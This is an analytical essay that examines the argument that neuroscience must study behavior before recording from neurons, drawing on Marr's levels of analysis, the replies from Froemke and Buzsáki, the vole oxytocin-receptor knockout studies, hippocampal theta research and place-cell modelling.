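# Replies to the claim that neuroscience must study behavior before recording from neurons

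## The claim that behavior must be studied first

Systems neuroscience is the study of how groups of neurons give rise to perception, thought and action. Researchers in the field study both what an animal does and what happens in its nervous system as it does it. The tools for collecting neural evidence have improved enormously since the early 2000s, and in February 2017 Krakauer, Ghazanfar and three colleagues complained in the journal *Neuron* that the study of behavior had suffered as a result. They argued in their paper, *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, that nobody will learn how a brain produces behavior just by recording from its cells or switching them on and off, and that behavioral work should usually come before neural work.

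The lead author, John Krakauer, is a neurologist and neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies how people control and learn movements. Reactions to the behavior-first critique, the argument he made with four co-authors, were divided. A columnist wrote in the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?* that most psychologists would probably find the message obviously true, while neuroscientists immediately began debating it on Twitter and in journal clubs. The debate is difficult partly because "behavior first" can mean at least three different things, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

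### Recording, switching and mapping neurons

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. To record them, researchers place fine electrodes in or near the cells, or give the cells a molecule that glows when they are active and film them through a microscope. Both methods produce a trace of activity over time, which researchers can line up with what the animal was doing. This can show that the activity and the behavior are correlated, but not whether the activity affected the animal's movements.

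Optogenetics goes further by letting researchers switch chosen neurons on or off in a living animal. They make the neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then shine light on them. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Optogenetics* traces the method to work in the 1970s by Dieter Oesterhelt and Walter Stoeckenius on a bacterial protein that lets ions flow when light strikes it. Researchers can call a group of neurons necessary for a movement if silencing the neurons abolishes the movement, and sufficient if activating them sets it off.

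A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every connection between them. Biologists have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans* since the 1980s, and they also know the worm's genome and cell types. Yet Krakauer and colleagues point out that biologists still only partly understand how this structure leads to the worm's behavior. In 2013 the United States government launched the BRAIN Initiative to develop better tools, Ed Yong reported in a February 2017 Atlantic article on the critique. Krakauer's co-author Asif Ghazanfar told Yong that he was using the new tools in his own laboratory. The dispute is about what neuroscientists can learn from these tools without first understanding behavior.

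### Marr's levels

Krakauer and colleagues borrow their framework from the vision scientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), Marr held that understanding a machine that processes information requires answering questions at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why it solves that problem. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses and the kind of symbols the procedure works on. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

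Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It computes addition, and Marr explains why using facts about shopping: buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier or on whether they are paid for in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithm is the one children learn, which adds Arabic numerals from the right and carries a digit where necessary. The implementation is wires and transistors, though a child with a pencil may be running the same algorithm. The levels are, in Marr's words, "coupled, but only loosely", so knowing one is seldom enough to determine the others.

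For that reason Marr urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from findings about neurons, particularly before knowing what information the system must represent. He thought psychophysics, the precise measurement of what people perceive, bears more directly on the algorithm, because different algorithms fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes mainly because of psychophysical evidence.

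Marr's best-known comparison is that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. Krakauer and colleagues apply his levels of analysis to the comparison, with flight as the bird's problem, flapping as its procedure, and feathers as some of the physical parts. Feathers have something to do with flight, but bats fly without them, and birds can fly without flapping. A person who had only an ostrich feather to study would be unlikely to arrive at the idea of flight.

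Marr said that aerodynamics, a theory of the problem, provides the context for understanding feathers. Krakauer and colleagues change the analogy slightly by replacing the theory with an observation, that birds get into the air by flapping their wings and not by wiggling their feet. Marr therefore supports having a theory of the task before interpreting the parts. The claim that this theory must come from behavioral experiments goes further, and it does not always hold, as the cash register example shows. According to *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Marr also aimed to recast the search for mechanism within the three levels rather than reject it.

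### The argument in premises

Krakauer and colleagues do not number the steps of their case, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Nobody knows in advance which level of brain organization matters for a given behavior.
2. Neural activity and behavior map many-to-many. Different circuits (sets of connected neurons that together carry out some operation) can produce the same behavior, and one circuit can take part in several behaviors.
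3. An experiment that shows a circuit to be necessary or sufficient for a behavior identifies a cause. It does not supply the algorithm.
4. Researchers can state what a neural result means only in higher-level concepts, which come from the study of behavior.
5. So, where the aim is to explain a behavior, behavioral research is, "for the most part, epistemologically prior".

Premise 1 concerns where to look in the brain. A behavior might depend on the properties of single cells, on a small circuit, or on activity across much of the brain, and a researcher cannot determine which from anatomy alone. Neural tissue can also probably do more than an animal ever uses it for. Krakauer and colleagues describe the activity that matters in natural life as a subset of all the patterns a brain could produce in a dish, and they warn that an artificial laboratory task may elicit responses the animal never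 uses elsewhere. Their analogy is a flock of birds. Programmers can reproduce flocking with a few simple rules, one of which is that each bird steers toward the average heading of its neighbors, but no one could have derived that rule by dissecting birds without also watching a flock.

Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist who develops recording tools, objected in The Atlantic that what neuroscientists don't understand is the level between single neurons and behavior, and that tools able to observe entire circuits will fix this. Krakauer answered that this only swaps "neuron" for "neural circuit" and repeats the mistake. He is right that a larger recording still needs interpreting, but it might also narrow down the possible interpretations, and the exchange did not settle whether it can.

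The first half of premise 2 is called multiple realizability, or, among biologists, degeneracy. For example, barn owls and gerbils both have to tell in the dark whether a sound comes from the left or the right. The owl's brain uses delay lines, which hold signals back by different amounts, and cells that respond when signals from the two ears arrive at once, so the position of the active cell indicates the direction of the sound. The gerbil's brain uses a different algorithm and different circuitry. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the properties of a single circuit are at best one instance of a solution and do not reveal a general design principle.

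The premise has two halves, and the difference between them matters more than proponents of the claim acknowledge. The first half, multiple realizability in the strict sense, is that many circuits can produce one behavior. If so, a person who knows the behavior cannot infer the circuit, but a person who knows the circuit might still be able to infer the behavior. The second half, that one circuit can serve several behaviors, blocks that other inference. Krakauer told the podcast host Jim Rutt, in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (April 2026), that the same neuron in the motor cortex might fire when he moves a finger, makes a fist or moves his arm. Multiple realizability in the strict sense is therefore at least as much of a problem for those who start from behavior as for those who start from neurons. It is a good reason to want both kinds of evidence, but hardly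 a reason to collect one before the other.

Premise 3 concerns optogenetics and related methods. Suppose silencing circuit X abolishes behavior Y. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as a causal fact but deny that it amounts to understanding, since someone can know the necessary and sufficient conditions for a behavior and still be far from knowing the rules that would make a robot perform it. They also object when journal articles go on to say, as they often do, that X "underlies" or "mediates" Y. They call these filler verbs because they restate the causal result without explaining how X works. As empirical evidence, they cite a study in which standard neuroscience methods failed to recover the known design of a simulated microprocessor.

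Premise 4 depends on the meaning of "mechanism". Krakauer and colleagues adopt the philosopher William Bechtel's definition, under which a mechanism is a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization, and so is responsible for some phenomenon. Anyone who calls a group of neurons a mechanism must therefore say what phenomenon it is responsible for, and that phenomenon belongs to the organized whole. As they put it, "Ion channels do not beat, heart cells do." Attributing to a part what is true only of the whole is the mereological fallacy. They give as an example the claim that mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another act, understand the other's intentions.

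In a conversation with Rutt, Krakauer warned against applying behavioral concepts directly to neural data, which is tempting if neural results need those concepts. The motor cortex is partly responsible for movement, but nobody says that the motor cortex is moving. Premise 4 is consistent with this warning only if behavioral words describe what the whole mechanism achieves, not its cells.

### Order, evidence and vocabulary

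Krakauer and colleagues conclude that no one can properly characterize the neural basis of behavior "without first allowing for independent detailed study of the behavior itself". This combines two separable requirements, one about timing ("first") and one about evidence ("independent"), and the premises do not support them equally.

According to the order claim, researchers should do behavioral experiments before neural ones. The main support for this claim is premise 1. If nobody knows where in the brain to look, and any large recording contains countless patterns that might be interesting, then a hypothesis about the behavior narrows the search. This is an argument about efficiency, and it supports a rule about order only with two further assumptions. The first is that the hypothesis has to come from behavioral experiments, rather than from common knowledge, evolutionary reasoning or earlier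 neural data. The second is that searching without a hypothesis fails too often to be worth the effort.

Krakauer and colleagues rely on history to argue that behavior must be studied first. They quote Richard Dawkins's 1976 remark that biologists inferred the major principles of genetics from external evidence long before anyone thought seriously about the molecular structure of the gene. Their own four success cases are the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease, sound localization in birds and mammals, the way weakly electric fish avoid jamming each other's electric sense, and motor learning. Because advocates of the method picked these cases, they show that it can work but are weak evidence of how often the alternatives fail. Motor learning also supports the argument less clearly than the other three cases. By Krakauer and colleagues' own account, researchers have made considerable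 progress in finding out how the circuitry of the cerebellum learns from errors, a program that Marr himself began in the belief that he could infer the mechanism from the circuit. Behavioral experiments added the finding that several other learning processes run alongside this one.

The evidence claim is that a statement about what neurons are for needs independent behavioral evidence, whether gathered before or after the recording. Premises 2 and 3 support this rather well. If one circuit can serve several behaviors, and a causal experiment leaves open which algorithm the circuit uses, then neural data alone will often fail to settle what the circuit does. But a behavioral experiment could settle it equally well after the recording as before. The critics apply the evidence claim to mirror neurons when they object that no one had separately tested whether the monkey understood anything.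 A test run after the recordings would have answered this objection.

The vocabulary claim is that researchers can interpret neural results only in concepts taken from behavior or psychology. It rests on premise 4. Because it is a claim about meaning, it does not imply that behavioral studies must come first. A scientist who already has the concept of hunting can record from a hunting owl without first running a behavioral experiment, and will still describe the results in terms of hunting. Whether existing concepts are good is a separate question, and improving them might well require careful behavioral work.

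### How firmly the critics hold to the order

Krakauer and colleagues qualify the claim in several ways in their *Neuron* paper. They write that the study of neural implementation should follow behavioral work "in most cases", and that behavioral experiments are "often" a necessary first step. After that step, findings about behavior and implementation inform each other in a "mutually beneficial knowledge loop". Behavior comes first only when the aim is to explain some behavior, so research on topics such as the biophysics of receptors can proceed without behavioral work. They also call for pluralism, with behavioral work providing understanding and neural interventions testing causality. Studying behavior first is therefore a default with exceptions, and it applies only to the start of an investigation.

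Speaking to The Atlantic the same month, Krakauer was much blunter. He was afraid that colleagues would agree with the paper, carry on as before and add some better behavioral studies on the side. "You've got to do the behavior first," he said, and compared the alternative to flying a plane while building it. Ghazanfar said he had followed this order himself, studying the vocal behavior of marmoset monkeys for seven years before running experiments on the circuitry to test specific ideas. Krakauer was making the order claim without hedges, and the premises do not support so strong a claim. The unhedged claim is also hard to reconcile with the knowledge loop, which more or less proposes continuing to study the brain while the behavioral work is still under way.

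By April 2026 Krakauer had gone back to the milder version. When Rutt asked what it meant for behavior to be epistemically prior, he answered that researchers looking for the neural basis of a behavior had better know its component parts, so that they correlate neurons with the right thing. A person who is running also breathes, swings their arms and has a beating heart, so someone studying how the spinal cord is related to running has to decide beforehand which of these to set aside. He preferred to study the goal of the behavior first, then the algorithm, then the neural correlates, and he said his point was about "the direction of the scientific project".

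His reasons were practical. He argued that an algorithm is often easier to find through behavior, and that there are few good examples of anyone recovering one by starting with neural tissue. He said he was not trying to curtail work at any level. He considered a connectome useful to consult once one has a hypothesis. On whether a wiring pattern might itself suggest hypotheses, he said "Maybe", adding that he was not fully convinced. He also thought that when a problem such as sound localization has two possible algorithms, neural recordings can decide between them. He thought the same approach might extend to artificial neural networks, which he called "a new creature" for neuroscience and psychology to study.

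His co-author David Poeppel had softened the claim earlier. In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) wrote that progress requires taking behavioral and neurobiological evidence seriously "in the same way", but added that the relation may tilt toward behavior. This is the evidence claim with a mild preference for behavior. The order claim, in the form its proponents have defended most consistently, is a rule of thumb about where to begin, and its value depends on how well starting elsewhere has worked.

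The replies to the critique target different claims. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, objects that most behaviors lack the kind of formal theory that guided the four success cases, and that generalists such as mice and humans may have no native habitat by which to define their natural behavior. If he is right, there is often no settled behavior to study first, which mainly weakens the order claim. György Buzsáki, the neuroscientist whom Poeppel and Adolfi were answering, wants neuroscience to draw its vocabulary from brain mechanisms, which challenges both the vocabulary claim and the order claim. The reply that circuit data can suggest hypotheses about behavior challenges only the order claim, since a hypothesis drawn from a wiring map still needs a behavioral test. Those who stress that causal claims need intervention dispute the low value premise 3 places on causal results. They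 also limit the evidence claim, because behavioral evidence alone does not show which neurons produce a behavior. The case for studying behavior and mechanism together keeps the evidence claim but gives up the order claim. The review *Neuroscience of Behavior* (2025), for example, holds that neither perspective is sufficient in isolation.

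## What counts as behavior and whether it can be known in advance

The claim that neuroscientists must study behavior before recording from neurons presupposes that they can identify and describe a behavior before they know much about the neurons involved. But biologists do not agree on what counts as behavior. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the study of animal behavior as a product of evolution), defined it as "the total movements made by the intact animal". In 2009 Levitis and two colleagues surveyed working scientists and proposed defining it as what whole organisms, alone or in groups, do or refrain from doing in an internally coordinated response to internal or external stimuli, except for changes more easily understood as development. A mouse that freezes at the sight of a hawk is behaving by Levitis's definition but arguably not by Tinbergen's, since it has stopped moving.

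Krakauer and colleagues quote both definitions and want something narrower. They regard behavior as something that evolved, like the shape of a bone, so a response counts as behavior only after someone has worked out its part in "what the animal does to ensure its survival in its native habitat". By this definition, bats that hunt insects through a dark forest are behaving, and so are rodents that run from a diving hawk but ignore birds of similar size flying straight over. A coordinated reaction that nobody has connected to the animal's life is only a "stimulus response". The two are easy to confuse because animals are always moving and reacting to something.

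On this definition, scientists cannot know at the outset whether they are measuring behavior, and the critics' own success cases show that the answer can come late. Watanabe and Takeda described the electric fish's jamming avoidance in 1963. They picked up a fish's own field in a small tank, altered its frequency slightly and played it back, and the fish changed the frequency of its discharge. Krakauer and colleagues concede that the pair may have discovered it as a stimulus response. Slow movement in Parkinson's disease fits the definition even less well, because it is a symptom and no one thinks it evolved to help the patient. The critics allow that any perturbation of an animal can start a productive line of research. Their definition therefore works better as a standard for a finished explanation than as a condition for starting one.

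### Froemke's objection to native habitats

Froemke, a neuroscientist at New York University, doubts that anyone can meet the standard for generalists such as mice and humans, which survive by adapting to whatever surroundings they live in. He argues that the native habitat of the common laboratory mouse is now the vivarium, the building where institutions keep their animals, and that it is richer than people assume because mice there watch and interact with one another for long periods. He also asks whether it is natural behavior for humans to send a robot to Mars or attend an online seminar. He thinks it is more useful to ask what animals can do when something unexpected happens than what they do on a normal day.

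In *Neuroscience, naturally*, a March 2026 episode of the Big Biology podcast, host Marty Martin worried that biologists may have spent years studying traits that would never exist in nature. His co-host Cameron Ghalambor replied that mice adapted to the laboratory may respond to it differently from how wild mice respond to their own environment. If so, calling the vivarium a habitat lets the laboratory mouse's behavior count as natural, but that behavior is less informative about other animals. This is a problem because few neuroscientists study laboratory mice for their own sake.

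Froemke would rather ask which actions let animals survive and reproduce across a range of changing and dangerous environments than define natural behavior by frequency. A definition by frequency would count common actions as natural and improbable ones as abnormal, but rare events can matter most. Childbirth takes up very little of a life but shapes much of the rest of it, and a person with a major psychiatric disorder spends most moments sleeping, eating or walking about like anyone else. Like the critics, Froemke judges behavior by what it does for survival, and he drops only their requirement that it be judged in a single habitat.

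### Artificial tests and natural settings

One of Froemke's favorite experiments concerns hearing. The folds of the outer ear strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and people use the resulting pattern to tell whether a sound comes from above or below. In *Relearning sound localization with new ears*, Hofman, Van Riswick and Van Opstal (1998) changed this pattern by fitting molds in the ears of four adults, who wore them for six weeks without any training. According to Discover's *What's a Pinna For?*, the four were the researchers and a student, and they kept the molds in day and night. When they tried to look toward loudspeakers, they at first badly misjudged how high the loudspeakers were, but could still tell left from right. Their accuracy returned over several weeks. After taking the molds out, they could immediately locate sounds with their own ears again, so the brain must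 be able to store more than one mapping from sound to position and switch between them.

Nobody could have learned this by watching people go about their lives, because adults' ears do not change shape overnight. But the experimenters drew their conclusions about the brain from precise measurements of behavior, without recording from neurons, which is the kind of work the critics want more of. Researchers on motor learning, another of the critics' success cases, also disturb people's movements artificially and study how they correct them. The ear-mold experiment is evidence against the native-habitat definition of behavior, but it barely weakens the claim that neuroscientists must study behavior before recording from neurons. The same is true of Froemke's suggestion that a theory of a behavior may be possible only after researchers have tested animals under highly artificial conditions, because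 those tests can be behavioral.

In *The ontological status of behaviour*, De Marco (2026) defends the primacy of behavior with examples at least as artificial. By the 1920s Ivan Pavlov's laboratory was giving dogs discrimination problems that had no solution, and some dogs developed lasting withdrawal and agitation, which Pavlov called experimental neurosis. De Marco argues that such breakdowns reveal features of an animal's organization that normal functioning hides. Evidently, one can put behavior first without insisting on natural behavior.

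The fullest recent case for natural behavior comes from Ulanovsky's book *Natural Neuroscience* (2025). He begins with jumping spiders, which plan routes through branches to reach a fly. When a spider stops on the way, it turns to face the fly even if leaves are hiding it. Laboratories usually use flat drawings, such as a circle of short lines among other short lines, to study how animals and people analyze a scene. Ulanovsky objects to the method of changing one factor at a time. It works for the pressure of a gas, to which temperature and volume contribute separately, but he thinks the causes of complex behavior are too interwoven for it. He accepts that every experiment needs some control and asks how much researchers lose by adding more.

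Some behaviors seem to need the right surroundings. The Transmitter's *Wild and free* describes seals that, during REM sleep in the ocean, turn belly up and spiral slowly downward, hundreds of meters below the surface. A researcher who studies wild rodents said, "You cannot see that in a pool." Together, the seals and the ear molds are good evidence that both artificial and natural settings can keep a behavior from appearing, but neither example supports a general preference for one kind of setting.

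Part of the dispute is about what makes behavior natural. Froemke says that a larger enclosure with dirt and changes of temperature is no more natural than a small test chamber, since researchers using either one record what animals spontaneously do in a defined space. But the neuroethologists in a Big Think article also ask whether the species typically performs the action, whether the setting lets it unfold and whether the animal is free to move. Michael Yartsev, whose thesis Froemke likens to the critics' native-habitat definition, called his 2026 review *Natural behavior is what you do, not just where you are*. He had earlier co-written *Natural behavior is the language of the brain* (2022) with Miller, Gire and colleagues. If naturalness depends mainly on the action, an animal can behave naturally in a laboratory, and Froemke's objection about dirt is weaker.

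Which actions count as natural behavior is still hard to say. Ulanovsky classes studies of human working memory, in which people memorize lists, as highly artificial, but Froemke answers that most schoolchildren memorize multiplication tables. A skeptic quoted by Big Think thought that whether something is unnatural depends on what the researcher is trying to study. That seems right for working memory, because memorizing a list of words is a reasonable test of how much people can hold in mind but a poor test of how they remember a conversation.

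The larger problem for the order claim is that the critics want behavior that is both natural and well described before recording starts, but natural behavior is harder to characterize in advance. *Neuroscience needs (natural/istic) behavior*, a 2026 Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium with Ulanovsky among the speakers, notes in its abstract that laboratory tasks yield well-defined measures such as reaction times and error rates, so researchers can interpret neural responses against a behavioral structure they already know. Naturalistic settings bring out qualitatively different behavior.

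Krakauer and colleagues' answer is to recreate a simplified part of the animal's world in an experiment that researchers can control and repeat. Their best example is the zebrafish larva, which hunts single-celled *Paramecia*. Observers of free-swimming larvae found that a larva's eyes turn inward together when it detects prey and during no other behavior. Researchers can therefore hold a larva still in agar, show it artificial prey on a small screen, and use the eye movement to check that it is hunting. Here the behavioral work had to come first. But the method depends on a distinctive outward sign, which many behaviors lack.

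### Filming first and choosing later

Another option is to record everything an animal does and decide afterwards which parts matter. Froemke describes a 2026 study in which Bedbrook and colleagues continuously filmed 81 African killifish from adolescence until death, tracked their movements with software, and compared those movements with lifespan. Neither size nor feeding predicted a longer life. Fish that spent more time inactive early on died sooner, and fish with a higher peak speed tended to live longer, with a correlation of 0.35.

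Krakauer and colleagues warned in 2017 that blindly collecting huge behavioral datasets would not produce the functional analyses they wanted. The killifish study supports their warning in one respect. The team found a useful predictor, but a correlation does not show what function inactivity serves, and an inactive fish may be unwell. Froemke grants that such studies are still largely correlative, because death usually comes too long after any one choice for researchers to connect the two. He prefers outcomes that occur within minutes or days, such as whether an animal's young survive.

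### Voles without oxytocin receptors

Prairie voles form lasting pairs. Sue Carter, Lowell Getz and colleagues noticed that their traps tended to catch wild prairie voles in pairs, often the same two, while montane voles usually turned up alone. To study this indoors, researchers developed the partner preference test. In a common version, they tether a vole's partner at one end of an enclosure and a stranger at the other, let the vole roam for three hours, and measure how long it huddles with each. Drugs that block the receptor for the hormone oxytocin disrupted the preference for the partner, and for some 30 years scientists considered the receptor essential to the bond.

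Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of voles without a working oxytocin receptor. They housed each knockout vole with a mate for a week and then ran the test. Males and females from all three lines huddled with their partners about as much as normal voles did. Marks (2023), in *Fresh Questions About Oxytocin as the ‘Love Hormone’ Behind Pair Bonding*, an article from the University of California, San Francisco, announced that the result overturned a decades-old dogma.

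Froemke denies that the experiment showed the receptor to be dispensable for bonding, since a preference test measures only a small part of bonding. He notes that about half of the knockout mothers' litters survived, compared with nearly all of the normal mothers'. Berendzen and colleagues report a more mixed picture, in which the drop in litter survival was statistically significant in only one of the two lines they compared. But the surviving pups of knockout mothers weighed less, and all six mothers that died during the study were knockouts.

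The same laboratory then varied how long the voles had lived together. According to Froemke, normal voles had formed a partner preference after six hours, while knockout voles had not but showed a normal one after five days. Reviewers for eLife judged the evidence in this follow-up, *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, solid but asked for larger samples and more thorough measurement of behavior. In *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*, Black, Komatsu and colleagues extended the comparison beyond mates and found that knockout voles were less selective about their companions.

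*Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, which complicate the pattern. The researchers tested females after six hours, and the ten knockouts preferred their partners just as normal females did. They tested males after five days, and three of the nine knockouts strongly preferred the stranger, while all ten normal males preferred their partners. Long and colleagues conclude that the receptor is not strictly necessary for a partner preference but may speed its development. The groups were small, so the apparent effects of sex and timing could easily change again with more data.

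Even so, the vole studies support the evidence claim well. The 2023 conclusion about the receptor changed because researchers measured more behavior, at more times and in more situations. Better behavioral measurement will not settle everything, because the older drug studies blocked the receptor in adults, whereas knockout voles lack it from conception and may have developed some way to compensate. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in the production of oxytocin or a related hormone, but they could not rule out subtler changes.

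The case gives less support to the claim that behavioral work must come first. Researchers had relied on the partner preference test for years, and the knockout voles gave them a reason to look for what it missed. A defender could still say that Berendzen and colleagues should have mapped the time course of bonding before removing the receptor. They chose a week because earlier work had shown it was long enough for a bond to form. That makes sense for asking whether voles can bond without the receptor, but much less sense for asking how quickly they do.

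## Whether research should start from psychological terms or from the brain

Measuring a behavior more thoroughly, as the vole researchers did, helps only if the concept behind the measurements is good. György Buzsáki, who studies brain rhythms at New York University, thinks neuroscientists use many poor concepts and should get better ones from the brain. He first argued this in 2001, in a review that a prominent journal invited and then rejected "for the sake of the journal". Nearly two decades later he submitted the same text elsewhere, and three of the four referees asked only for minor revisions. He published it unrevised, with a new foreword, as *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020). By then he had expanded the argument into a book, *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019).

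Buzsáki argues that neuroscience "should start with the brain" and derive from it descriptions of behavior that any laboratory can use. This is nearly the opposite of the behavior-first critique. Yet his foreword lists Krakauer and colleagues among the investigators "perhaps thinking along similar lines", because they too object to circular explanations. If people remember because they have memory, and have memory because they remember, then "memory" is both the explanation and the thing to be explained. Krakauer and colleagues make a similar complaint about filler verbs such as "underlies", but they would avoid circularity through behavioral experiments rather than the recordings Buzsáki favors.

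### Terms from folk psychology

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs, wishes and feelings. Buzsáki holds that neuroscientists took most of their terms for mental life from it, by way of philosophy and early psychology. His usual example is the list in William James's 1890 textbook, which includes attention, imagination, reasoning, emotion and will. Researchers pick a term from such a list, put people or animals in a situation supposed to require what it names, and look for the part of the brain that responds. They assume that the term names one real thing with its own mechanism.

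He illustrates the problem with an imaginary brain-imaging study of greediness, in which three brain areas become more active when people behave greedily. A change in the subjects' heart rate or breathing may have caused the activity, or the activity may reflect signals arriving from elsewhere rather than anything the three areas do themselves. Better experiments could rule out both possibilities, but they could not show that a colleague was wrong to say the task measured selfishness or stinginess, because nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as greed and nothing else.

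Buzsáki also argues that the functions psychologists and philosophers have named cannot all have their own place in the human cortex, because they far outnumber the 52 areas that anatomists distinguish by cell structure. This is a good argument against assigning one function to each area, but a weak one against the terms themselves, since one circuit can take part in several behaviors, as Krakauer and colleagues stress.

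In a podcast debate, Brain Inspired's *BI 084 György Buzsáki and David Poeppel* (2020), the neuroscientist Paul Cisek cited an estimate by Russell Poldrack that about 80 percent of the psychological terms in use today existed in 1800. Buzsáki objects to where the boundaries of the old concepts lie, but not to the old words themselves. He is happy to keep a word once somebody has tied it to a mechanism, just as physicists kept "atom" after they learned that atoms can be divided.

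He gave two examples of how brain research might redraw them. Imaging studies found that the same brain structures are active when people recall the past and when they think about the future, so he suspects that memory, planning and imagination, which textbooks treat in separate chapters, are the same thing. He also thinks attention is nothing more than gain, an increase in how strongly neurons respond. Running also raises gain in a mouse's brain, so he calls attention internalized running speed.

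Neither idea follows from the neural findings alone. Memory and planning could share a circuit and still be different abilities. To show that they are the same ability, researchers would also need behavioral evidence, for example that people who lose one always lose the other.

*How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* makes a complaint similar to Buzsáki's, that psychological concepts link people's behavior to their circumstances and do not fit the mechanisms by which neurons produce that behavior. But it also lists concepts that neuroscientists got from their own experiments, such as the synapse and the ion channel. These concepts describe parts of the nervous system and their functions, whereas Buzsáki wants a vocabulary for behavior, and nobody has shown that recordings can supply one.

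### The theta rhythm

Buzsáki's main evidence comes from his own field. The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, often produces a regular electrical wave of roughly 4 to 12 cycles a second, called the theta rhythm. The rhythm comes and goes as an animal's behavior changes, and researchers have tried since the mid-twentieth century to find out which behavior it accompanies.

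Endre Grastyán, Buzsáki's mentor in Hungary, concluded from observing cats that theta accompanies the orienting response, in which an animal turns toward something new. Other researchers proposed attention, perception or working memory, all of which concern how the brain takes in information. Then Cornelius Vanderwolf, who worked with rats, announced that theta goes with voluntary movement. Buzsáki, then a student, thought this was ridiculous and set out to refute it by finding theta in animals that were not moving. Each time he or someone else reported such a case, the reply was that the animal had been planning to move. No one could explain planning in terms of neurons, so the argument made no progress.

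When Buzsáki later joined Vanderwolf's laboratory, he recalls, researchers had already linked theta to nearly every term in the psychological dictionary. His timeline shows that these proposals peaked in the 1970s and then became less frequent. When he wrote the essay in 2001, after fifty years and hundreds of experiments, most of the field still had not accepted any one term.

He did find that most of the proposed correlates are preparatory behaviors, which bring an animal closer to some goal. Theta is absent during consummatory behaviors such as eating, drinking and grooming, and when the animal is still or in deep sleep. He suggests that a rhythm may simply put neurons in a state in which they can carry out certain computations. If so, it should occur during a broad class of behaviors, and researchers were wrong to look for a single one.

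The theta case shows that a search through existing terms can fail for decades, but it is less clear that starting with the brain would have avoided the failure. Buzsáki's summary relies on a distinction between preparatory and consummatory behavior that he credits to a 1906 book, written long before anyone recorded theta. The argument with Vanderwolf's supporters stalled because nobody had a test for planning that did not depend on theta. Krakauer and colleagues found the same fault in the mirror neuron research, and their remedy, an independent behavioral test, would have suited the theta argument too.

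In the podcast debate, Buzsáki described using hippocampal theta to settle an argument about behavior. If a sound regularly comes before food, animals start to approach the loudspeaker. He and others had argued endlessly over whether the animals treat the loudspeaker as a substitute for food, which would make the approach consummatory, or are preparing for something. He put an electrode in the hippocampus, saw theta every time, and considered the matter closed within an hour. Adolfi, in *How does cognitive neuroscience make progress?*, cites the story as an example of the illusion that a brain recording can be an unbiased, independent observation. The recording was informative only because researchers had already watched animals eat, drink and walk and noted when theta appeared. The theta may also have reflected only the walking. If Vanderwolf was right, a rat shows theta whenever it walks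 up to something, whatever it takes that thing to be.

### Measuring the error of a behavioral description

Buzsáki's second complaint is that neuroscientists have no measure of how wrong they are when they link a behavior to brain activity. In a typical experiment, he says, 30 percent of the recorded neurons fire more when the experimenter changes something, 30 percent fire less and the rest do not respond. Nothing in those numbers tells anyone what the structure is for, so laboratories settle the question by consensus. He proposed to replace consensus with a calculation:

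1. Record many neurons at once while an animal behaves, and track the behavioral variable of interest, such as the animal's position.
2. Take one neuron and predict its spikes, the brief pulses it fires, from the behavioral variable alone.
3. Predict the same spikes from the activity of the other recorded neurons.
4. Compare the two. The amount by which the behavioral prediction falls short is the error for that neuron.
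5. Repeat this for every neuron to see how well the behavioral description fits the whole population.

The reasoning is that other neurons cause a neuron to fire, so a large enough sample of them should predict its spikes about as well as anything can. That prediction is a benchmark that does not depend on the experimenter's choice of behavior. If a group of neurons only computed position, position would predict their spikes almost as well as the neurons predict one another. If smell or past experience also affected them, position would predict their spikes less accurately.

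Researchers have since made comparisons of this kind. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2016), in *Collective behavior of place and non-place neurons in the hippocampal network*, imaged 78 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus while the mouse ran along a virtual track. Of these, 32 were place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. At any moment each neuron is either active or silent, so the group has 2^78 possible states, far too many to measure how often each one occurs. The researchers therefore built the most random model that reproduces how often each neuron is active and how strongly each pair is correlated. The model has one number for each neuron's own tendency to be active and one for the strength of each pair's coupling. To predict whether a neuron is active, one adds its own number to its couplings with the other neurons that are active at that moment. The higher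 the total, the more likely the neuron is to be active.

The model contained no information about behavior. It accurately predicted each neuron's activity from the activity of the others, regardless of how well that neuron tracked position. It also did better than the classical picture, in which each place cell signals location independently. Meshulam and colleagues concluded that the network encodes more than place. In Buzsáki's terms, explaining the neurons' activity by position leaves a substantial error.

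That error may have more to do with the experimenters' list of behavioral variables than with the neurons, though. Chadwick, van Rossum and Nolan (2015), in *Independent theta phase coding accounts for CA1 population sequences*, reexamined an earlier analysis of place cells. That analysis had found that the activity of other neurons improved the prediction of a place cell's spikes even after accounting for the animal's location and the cell's timing within the theta cycle. This looked like evidence that the cells were coordinating with one another. But the analysis had ignored the animal's direction of travel, which also affects a place cell's timing at a given spot. Chadwick and his co-authors simulated neurons that had no influence on each other, applied the earlier analysis, and found the same apparent coordination. It disappeared when they accounted for direction. In a further simulation,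 shared changes in firing with running speed produced some additional apparent coordination.

In real recordings, with location, speed and direction-dependent timing all included, adding the other neurons improved the prediction for only about 32 percent of place cells. The figure was 38 percent for independent simulated neurons and 84 percent for interacting ones, so the real cells looked independent.

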